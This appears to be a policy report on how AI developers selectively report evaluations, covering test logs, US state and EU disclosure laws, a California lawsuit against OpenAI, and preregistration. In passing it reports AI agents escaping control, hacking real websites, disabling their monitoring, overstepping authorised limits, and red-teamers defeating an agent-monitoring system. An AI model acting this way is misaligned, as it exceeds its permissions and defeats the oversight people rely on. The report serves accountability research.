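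The most visible development since then is an exercise at OpenAI that METR lists under October 22. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its own agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. It isn't clear that the pledge led to this exercise, because a METR employee had already spent three weeks on a similar one at Anthropic, which METR reported in March, six months before Amodei's essay. Both exercises tested security and monitoring, not whether the companies had published all their evaluation results.

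### What test logs would add

To check whether a developer left tests out of its report, a reviewer would need the developer's test logs, the records that software makes when it runs an evaluation. A useful log would list each test's name, the model version, the harness, the start and end times, and the score. It would include runs that the developer abandoned or never reported, so it could provide the independent list of tests that outsiders now have to piece together from incomplete evidence.

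With the log, the reviewer would know how many runs the developer did for each published score and when each test ended. She could also compare the publication rates of favourable and unfavourable results directly. The public would need only the totals, so the developer could keep hazardous answers and commercial details secret.

She wouldn't have to examine every entry. If a developer has left a share q of its evaluations out of its public documents, a random sample of n evaluations from a long log will include at least one of them with probability

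1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a developer left 5% of its evaluations out of the report, a reviewer who checked a random sample of 59 evaluations against the report would have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If the developer left out 10%, the reviewer would need to check only 29 for the same chance. The reviewer would then have to ask why each missing evaluation was left out.

Reviewers can find incidents in logs as well as scores. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests on a large scale. This suggests that Anthropic took until July to disclose the breaches mostly because it discovered them late, rather than because it delayed reporting them. It also suggests that anyone with access to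 the records and a reason to look could have found the evidence earlier. METR had recommended in its pilot review that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and share them with reviewers.

The developer supplies the log, so it could be incomplete. Staff might run an informal test on another system, or delete a run they considered a false start. The reviewer could check the log against evaluations she knows about from other sources, such as interviews with former employees. If they describe 20 internal tests and the log contains 18 of them, it is probably missing about a tenth of the tests of that kind. She could also compare the log with records the developer keeps for other purposes, such as bills for computing time, which would be harder to alter unnoticed.

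## What disclosure laws reveal and what they leave hidden

METR has seen unpublished results only when developers agreed to show them, but a law can make disclosure mandatory. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish information or give it to a named body. None of these laws makes a developer publish a list of the evaluations it has run, which is what an analyst most needs.

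For each duty, the table shows whether the developer must disclose that it ran a test, the result, the date and the method, and who must receive the disclosure.

| Duty | That a test took place | Result | Date | Method | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: report at release | Summary of risk assessments | Summary | No | No | The public |
| California, New York and Illinois: report on internal use | Summary of any risk assessment | Probably, within the summary | No | No | A state agency, in confidence |
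| Illinois: annual audit from 2028 | Only if the auditor mentions it | Only if the auditor mentions it | No | The audit's method, not the tests' | The public and the state, with redactions |
| EU: documents for the regulator | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Yes | The AI Office |
| EU code of practice: public summary | High-level description | High-level description | No | No | The public, in some cases |

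### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter requirements apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models, such as the release date and intended uses, but not test results.

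A large developer has four duties that bear on evaluations:

- It must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and then follow it.
- By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk carried out under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.
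- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.
- It must tell the same office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

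Read literally, the second duty covers every such assessment under the framework. A large developer that published its reassuring assessments and left out an alarming one would break the law, so SB 53 prohibits one kind of selective reporting. But one assessment can draw on many evaluations. Suppose a developer runs 20 hacking tests, its model exceeds a warning level on four, and the developer still concludes that the risk is acceptable. It could summarise the assessment and its conclusion in two sentences without mentioning those four tests.

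Such a summary might break a different rule, SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. But the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer with plausible reasons for discounting the four tests would have a defence.

### New York and Illinois

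New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law applies from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's definitions and reporting duties word for word. The summaries of internal-use assessments go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, which covers their owners, addresses and contacts but not their tests.

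Illinois became the third state to use this template when it enacted SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes two additions that could help an analyst, including a requirement that developers provide summaries of their assessments in a machine-readable format, which would make it much easier to build a matrix of evaluations across many releases.

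Illinois also requires large AI developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

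The audit covers compliance with the act's requirements on frameworks, reports and honest statements. An auditor could therefore check whether a transparency report left out an assessment that the framework called for. She doesn't have to count evaluations or compare the published ones with the rest, and the developer can stop her from copying material or taking notes. The developer then redacts her report, publishes it within 30 days, and sends the state the redacted copy.

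MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later. But the act's text also delays the duty to have a framework until 2028. The transparency reports summarise assessments made under that framework, so Illinois may not be able to require much in those reports in 2027. The delay matters little for developers that already have a framework for California.

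### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Regulators in the EU can see far more. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, results, criteria and metrics. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand the documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it.

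The code of practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. When signatories put a model on the European market, they give the AI Office a model report containing their risk assessments and the evaluations behind them. They promise to publish a summary only so far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

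Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by requesting information, evaluating models itself and imposing fines. The AI Office could therefore compare a model report with the system card to identify results the public never saw. Researchers can't make the same comparison, because officials have to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They could request the report under the EU's rules on access to documents, but these protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

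The White House accord of September 2026 adds no disclosure requirements. The heads of six companies, or their representatives, signed what the administration called a "joint commitment" to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The commitment is voluntary, and a company can have robust internal controls without publishing any results.

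### What an analyst still can't compare

The earlier matrix for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had ten evaluations. At most three of them (Capture-the-Flag, SRE-Bench and Impossible ExploitGym) bear on catastrophic risk as the state laws define it. The other seven cover subjects such as science questions, mathematics and the use of software. None of these duties would stop OpenAI from omitting Sol's score on Humanity's Last Exam, the rival scores on ARC-AGI-3, or the results of most safety tests that concern ordinary customers, such as tests for errors in health advice.

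In the areas the laws cover, each developer chooses its own tests. Two companies could publish proper summaries of their hacking assessments with no tests in common. A company could also replace a test its new model did badly on, unless its framework promised that test.

Transparency reports also leave out when each test ended. They give the model's release date, but an analyst still can't tell from that whether the developer had known about an unwelcome result for a week or for six months. The analyst may not even be sure that a law applies, since the thresholds depend on the amount of computing power used, which developers often keep secret. The California Legislature seems to have noticed this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending new definitions, whether outsiders could verify which developers and models those definitions cover.

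### Redactions and public records

California lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

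Unlike METR, which read the passages Anthropic had removed, readers cannot check the stated reason for a redaction. The five-year rule is still valuable because it preserves the missing text in case a court or the attorney general later demands it. Vedula, Bero and colleagues could detect switched outcomes in the gabapentin trials only because the original protocols had survived.

But the rule applies only to information that a developer redacts from a document. A developer can hide a result more effectively by leaving it out of the summary, because the public then sees no redaction mark and this rule doesn't require the developer to keep the result.

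Researchers can't use public-records requests to get most of what developers send to the states. California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and reports from employees. Illinois exempts the same three, along with unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers.

New York also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments, though apparently with a drafting mistake. The exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers intended, so pointing out the mistake is unlikely to help a researcher much.

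Official statistics could eventually fill part of the gap. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals for critical safety incidents, but not for the assessments it receives. New York's annual reports start in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Both can include any information officials consider relevant to frontier model safety, so either state could publish how many internal-use assessments it had received and how many found a raised risk. An analyst could compare the second figure with the number of unfavourable assessments that developers had made public.

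### Should the laws require more?

The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, if a developer discovers that its agents can switch off the system that monitors them, a public report would reveal the weakness to attackers before the company could fix it. Developers may also write more candidly to an agency that keeps their reports secret.

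There are also good reasons to let developers choose the tests. OpenAI retired several benchmarks from one model to the next because they had become too easy, and a legislature could hardly amend a statute that fast. Politics also played a part. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, so demanding full test logs might have left California with no law at all. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that was much narrower than its predecessor.

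These arguments justify less secrecy than the laws allow. They are strongest for withholding methods and the details of dangerous results. They are much weaker for withholding the fact that a test took place, its date, and whether the model crossed the developer's own threshold, since publishing that information would give attackers little help. Even a test's name might reveal an unannounced product, but companies could avoid this by publishing the list of tests a few months late.

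### What employees may disclose

SB 53 protects some disclosures by employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. A developer can't stop or punish them for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

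Suppose an employee on the safety team knows that her company left an alarming assessment out of its transparency report. She could tell the attorney general even if her contract forbids it. If the company dismisses her and she shows that her disclosure contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53 doesn't protect an employee for talking to a journalist, an academic interviewer or METR. Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI concerned his communications with METR, which is not among the recipients the act lists. The act protects employees, which probably excludes outside evaluators who are bound by contract. It therefore does little for the kind of interview study described earlier, though an interviewer could tell respondents where they can safely report what they know.

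The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on general employment law. Illinois requires more of developers' internal reporting systems than California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Did OpenAI have to publish its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits. The test results clearly weighed against release, and the laws' wording mostly settles whether OpenAI had to publish them.

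California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. OpenAI could therefore have sent the model to a dozen outside evaluators without having to publish a report. It would have had to publish one if it had let business customers use the model for ordinary work, but nothing made public about the case suggests that it did.

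The rules on internal use are less clear. If OpenAI used the model internally and assessed the catastrophic risk from doing so, it owed the Office of Emergency Services a summary. Tests of whether a model respects its limits could belong in that assessment, since the act lists evading a user's control as one of three routes to catastrophe. But a model can overstep a user's instructions without putting 50 people in danger, so OpenAI could have treated them as tests of product quality. Either way, the office would have kept the summary secret.

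The tests would not normally count as a critical safety incident either. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count if it materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The same conduct during ordinary internal work might qualify. OpenAI would then have had 15 days to report it, again to an office that keeps such reports secret.

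SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a promise to publish can become a legal duty. But OpenAI's promise to publish capability evaluations covers only its three tracked categories, which don't include staying within a user's limits.

The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force, and both use California's definition of deployment, though Illinois adds an exception for research. In the EU, the model report is due when a model goes on the market. The AI Act's recitals generally exclude models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The AI Office would not have published OpenAI's results even if it had asked for them.

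None of these laws, as written, required OpenAI to publish its results for GPT-6.1 Astra. The public knows about the failure only from press reports and the company's voluntary statements.

This gap also affects what readers learn about released models. If OpenAI fixes the problem and releases the model under another name, its transparency report must cover that model's assessments but could arguably omit the earlier failures. Suppose a developer tests five equally unsafe versions, each with a 20% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer could release that version and truthfully report that it had passed. Arena's private variants allow the same kind of selection, but here the test is for safety.

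However, a duty to publish results for every shelved model would give developers less reason to be cautious, because they could expect embarrassment whether or not they released the model. OpenAI held its model back because of a bad result, which is what a regulator should want. A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to disclose failed versions only when they release a successor.

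### Penalties and the case against OpenAI

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, the maximum for these models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

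No fine under any of the four laws was publicly known by December 2026. The closest thing to enforcement is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents during testing. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law can also cover conduct that another statute makes unlawful, so the complaint could still include an argument based on SB 53.

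Several of the allegations are about disclosure. The state claims OpenAI assured the public it was running these tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to his office, OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

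OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. It also said the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The dispute over California's subpoena to OpenAI shows that test records can be hard to get even with legal powers. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

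The attorney general's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If the case produces a dated list of those incidents, an analyst could check how many of them OpenAI had already disclosed, and how quickly. But the list would contain incidents rather than evaluation results, and the state would have selected them to support its case.

Other official action was at an earlier stage. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories over possible dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI*. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Neither action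 is a finding that a company broke the law.

Grok 4.20 and the first Muse Spark came out after SB 53 took effect, and their safety documents are dated 28 and 20 days after launch, respectively. Either delay would be a breach only if the law covered that model and its developer hadn't published the required summaries elsewhere by launch. An analyst could search archived copies of the companies' websites before suggesting that either had broken the law.

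### Could a duty to disclose discourage testing?

If a developer must disclose the results of any test it runs, it can avoid bad publicity by not running the test. Suppose knowing a result is worth $2 million to the developer, while disclosing a bad one would cost it $10 million. It gains from testing only if the chance of a bad result is below 20%, so it will skip the tests it thinks are most likely to go badly.

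The public record can then become more misleading even though the developer publishes every result. Suppose ten possible tests each have a 10% chance of a bad result and another ten each have a 40% chance. If the developer ran all 20, it would expect five bad results, or 25%. If it skips the ten with a 40% chance, it expects one bad result in ten, or 10%.

A duty to test makes selective reporting harder. The EU AI Act imposes one, and SB 53 imposes a weaker version by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But a developer writes its own framework and could promise fewer tests in the next version. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so an analyst can at least compare versions to see which tests were dropped.

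There is no direct evidence so far that an AI developer has dropped a test because of these laws. This lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and a test that was never run is hard to detect. The nearest example is the allegation that Meta's lawyers discouraged some research on children. If true, it shows that legal caution can stop research, but it doesn't involve a duty to disclose AI evaluations.

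The lawsuit against OpenAI could lead developers to disclose either less or more. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites the company's own reports that its internal agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that publishing unfavourable findings helps plaintiffs. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so withholding findings carries legal risk too.

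An analyst could check whether the law discourages testing by comparing evaluations from before and after January 2026. If it does, tests for catastrophic risk should become rarer at the developers it covers, while tests on other subjects should not. Counts from system cards won't be enough, because the law also affects what developers publish. If testing fell while disclosure rose, the number of published tests might not change. The analyst would need the developers' test logs, or former employees who remember which tests their company used to run.

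## Registering evaluations before they are run

If developers listed their evaluations before running them, an analyst wouldn't have to piece the list together from system cards, test logs and former employees' memories. Preregistration means filing a study's plan in a dated record that the researcher can't quietly change. Because the plan is filed before anyone knows the result, the result can't affect whether the evaluation is listed. Anyone can later compare the list with what the developer published.

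A developer that registers an evaluation promises to run it, though it may still cancel. But this promise is far more specific than one in a safety framework.

### One entry, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking ability before deciding whether to release it. An entry in the register might look like this:

| Field | When the developer fills it in | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
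| Model version | Before the test | Release candidate 3 |
| Test | Before | 200 hacking tasks, version 2 |
| Main metric | Before | Share of tasks solved, averaged over five runs |
| Settings | Before | Standard harness, safeguards off, eight hours per task |
| Unfavourable if | Before | 50% or more, the level at which the developer's policy requires more safeguards |
| Dates | Before | Test on March 10 to 14, result due by May 1 |
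| Changes | During | March 11: limit raised to ten hours because the software was slow |
| Outcome | After | 54%, completed on March 15 |

The developer first registers the model version, so that it can't test several candidates and present the one that happened to score best as the only one tested. It then registers the test and the main metric. If it later highlights a different metric, readers will notice, as Vedula, Bero and colleagues did when they compared articles on gabapentin trials with the original protocols. The developer registers the settings for the same reason. If OpenAI had registered a harness for GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3, nobody would need to ask whether it chose the harness after seeing the scores.

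The due date should not depend on the model's release. Otherwise a developer that shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, would never have to complete the entry.

On the registered date, the developer enters the result or the reason there isn't one. "Cancelled on March 9 because we abandoned this candidate" would be a good reason. From the entry, the analyst also learns whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result. If the developer leaves the field blank, the analyst at least knows which test to ask about.

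### What registration achieved in medicine

A 1997 US law established ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials, but didn't require researchers to post their results there. In 2005, a committee of medical journal editors began to require that trials be registered before they started. A second US law, in 2007, required researchers to post basic results for many trials within a year of completion.

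*How Frequently Do the Results from Completed US Clinical Trials Enter the Public Domain?* (Saito and Gill, 2014) examined a random sample of 400 registered drug trials that finished in 2008. At least four years later, 229 had a journal article and another 53 had results only on the register. The remaining 118 (29.5%) had neither.

Trials funded solely by industry reached journals at about half the rate of other trials (adjusted hazard ratio 0.49; 95% CI, 0.36 to 0.66). When Saito and Gill also counted results posted on the register, the ratio rose to 0.84 and the difference was no longer significant (95% CI, 0.63 to 1.12). Companies had posted many results there without publishing them in journals, so the journal figure alone exaggerates how much they withheld. An analyst of AI evaluations should likewise look beyond the system card before calling a result missing.

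The legal deadline seems to have prompted companies to post results, since postings rose sharply about a year after trials ended, when results were due. The rise was clearest for late-stage trials, 58.3% of which eventually had results on the register. Companies took a median of 679 days to disclose late-stage results by either route, and 1,462 days for earlier-stage (phase 2) trials. The law exempted products that regulators hadn't yet licensed, which may explain part of this gap.

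Registration can help even where the law doesn't require it. In *Public availability of results of observational studies evaluating an intervention*, Baudart, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) followed 489 registered studies that recorded the safety of treatments without assigning patients to them. At least 30 months after completion, only 189 (39%) had results in a journal. The team used the register entries to find results for another 158 studies (94 on the register itself and 64 on companies' websites), bringing the total to 347 (71%).

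The team also wrote to the sponsors or investigators of 241 studies for which it had found no article. Only 52 replied, and 15 of them supplied an article. Searching with the register produced about ten times as many results as the emails did, which is a good argument for registration over the interviews described earlier.

In both projects, about 29% of the studies still had no public results. The register showed that these studies existed, but it didn't ensure that their results were published. Neither project compared favourable with unfavourable results, so the missing results alone don't establish selective reporting.

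### Accepting a study before its results exist

Some journals go further and offer Registered Reports. Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data, and reviewers judge the plan. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Researchers then have little reason to hide a null result, because it can no longer prevent publication.

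*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. The gap can't all be attributed to selective publication, because many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose this format when they are less sure of the answer. Even so, it is hard to believe that 96% of a field's hypotheses would turn out to be right.

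A developer that posts its own system card has no journal to make this commitment. An outside evaluator could get much the same protection from a contract that lets it publish the result, whatever it is, if the developer signs before the test. The contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly seeking in October 2026 would do the opposite.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

The most detailed proposal is the reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026 and drawn from 730 recommendations in 52 papers. Evaluators would commit to a plan before the run, with hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules, and record any later departures. Two other items deal directly with selective reporting. Evaluators would disclose whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and which legal or strategic constraints limited publication.

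Registering AI evaluations before they are run appears to be rare. The project designed its live tool around what published documents are likely to contain, and left commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. The tool does have a field for a link to a preregistration, but it was filled in for none of the 635 benchmarks covered. Blank fields don't prove that no plans exist, but this many suggest that registration is uncommon. The checklist was also still a draft, and the project was collecting experts' views on it.

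*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives full credit on one criterion only if a developer describes what evidence would have overturned its conclusion about a model's risk, and states whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's invented example, a developer sends five conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing. One is that the model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks. If the model meets any three conditions, the developer must raise the model's risk level.

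This would stop a developer from changing the threshold after seeing the score. It wouldn't give outsiders a list of planned tests. A developer could also meet the literal wording of the criterion by admitting that it had registered nothing. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues assessed in 2025 met even the first part of the criterion.

Singh and colleagues' proposed ban on retracting leaderboard scores would create a register as a side effect. Arena already records each private variant when a developer submits it. If the developer couldn't withdraw the score, readers would eventually see every variant's score and could adjust the best one for luck. So far, Arena applies such a rule only to models that are already public. A full ban might lead developers to submit fewer experimental models. Arena could reduce this deterrent by keeping the scores private until the developer releases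 one of the variants, then publishing them all.

Academic researchers have made more progress than developers, although AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) reviewed the practice. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a plan for future models to show that the plan was written before the results were known. It tested 14 existing models, registered its protocol on March 25, 2026, and then applied the protocol to six models that it counted as released afterwards.

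The first of the six, Grok 4.20, is an awkward case because it may have come out on March 10. The group may have used a later date, such as when the model was listed on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. A registered plan should define "release" precisely, for the same reason an analyst measuring delay has to.

No large AI developer appears to keep a public register of the evaluations it plans to run before a release.

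### Committing to a secret plan

A developer whose test plan is too sensitive to publish can still use a cryptographic hash to prove later that it wrote the plan by a certain date. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a second file with the same string.

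The developer would proceed as follows:

1. It writes the plan and adds a long random number, r.
2. It computes C = H(plan, r), where H is the hash function, and publishes C somewhere that an independent party dates.
3. It runs the test.
4. It releases the plan and r. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches C.

The random number r prevents outsiders from guessing the plan and checking their guesses against the hash. Suppose they know the whole plan except for a threshold, which is a whole-number percentage from 0% to 100%. Without r, they could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matches. If r has 128 random bits, they would also have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ values of r for each threshold.

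Researchers already use hashes for related purposes. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026), a test of AI models for biology, didn't keep its plan secret, but it includes SHA-256 hashes of its answer labels and data split, which readers can use to check that neither has changed since.

A matching hash proves that the plan existed by the published date and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the developer ran no other tests. A developer could run ten evaluations, publish hashes of the plans for three, and later reveal three plans that match, leaving no trace of the other seven evaluations.

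A developer could also commit to several versions of the same plan. Suppose it publishes two hashes, one for a plan that treats scores of 50% or more as dangerous and one for a plan that sets the threshold at 70%. If the model scores 60%, the developer opens the second plan and never mentions the first. A numbered register with a deadline for opening every entry would show readers that one commitment was still closed. The developer should therefore hash each plan separately and register all the hashes under its own name. It could then open plans that are safe to publish to everyone, and dangerous ones only to a body such as UK AISI.

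### Objections to registration

Developers test models frequently during training, often to see whether a change has helped. Registering every such run would make the important entries hard to find among thousands of trivial ones. A sensible rule would cover only tests that inform a release decision, such as those the safety framework requires or those that executives see before approving a launch. US law similarly exempted phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people, from the duty to post results.

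Under this exemption, a developer could try 20 tests informally, see five go badly, and register only the other 15. The register would then show 15 favourable results out of 15. To make this harder, each entry should disclose any earlier run of the same test on the model or its recent versions, as the *Evaluation Cards* checklist suggests. Regulators and customers could also refuse to count an unregistered test as evidence of safety, much as the medical editors refused to publish unregistered trials. A reviewer with access to the test logs could look for runs that should have been in the register.

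Developers can register dangerous tests without revealing them by publishing a hash of each entry instead of its contents. If even a test's name would reveal too much, the developer could register it as "biology, test 4" and give the details to a government institute. The public would still learn whether the developer had completed the test and whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Registration can also lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress, according to *Reproducibility*, though researchers recommend it overall. For a developer, the paperwork should be a small part of the cost of testing. If each entry took an hour, registering all 34 evaluations on OpenAI's July launch page would probably cost less than one run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

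A register can allow researchers to change a flawed plan as long as it keeps the original and dates each amendment. Having to stick to the original plan would be the more serious drawback of registration, since test software breaks and questions prove ambiguous. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered study of how models are ranked, logged 147 amendments and kept all its negative results. A reader who is suspicious of so many changes can examine each one, which she couldn't do if the researchers had rewritten the plan without a record.

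The hardest problem is that a developer can register a plan after it knows the result. In Baudart and colleagues' sample, researchers registered only 23% of the studies before starting them and 30% after completing them. A late entry still reveals that a study exists, but the researchers may have registered it because they liked the result. An independent timestamp shows when the developer filed the plan, but not whether the developer had already run the test.

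For the most important evaluations, an outside evaluator could withhold the questions until the developer has registered its plan, so that the developer can't rehearse on them beforehand. For other tests, a reviewer could compare the registration date with the start time in the test logs, and treat the results as unregistered if the developer filed its plan after the first run.
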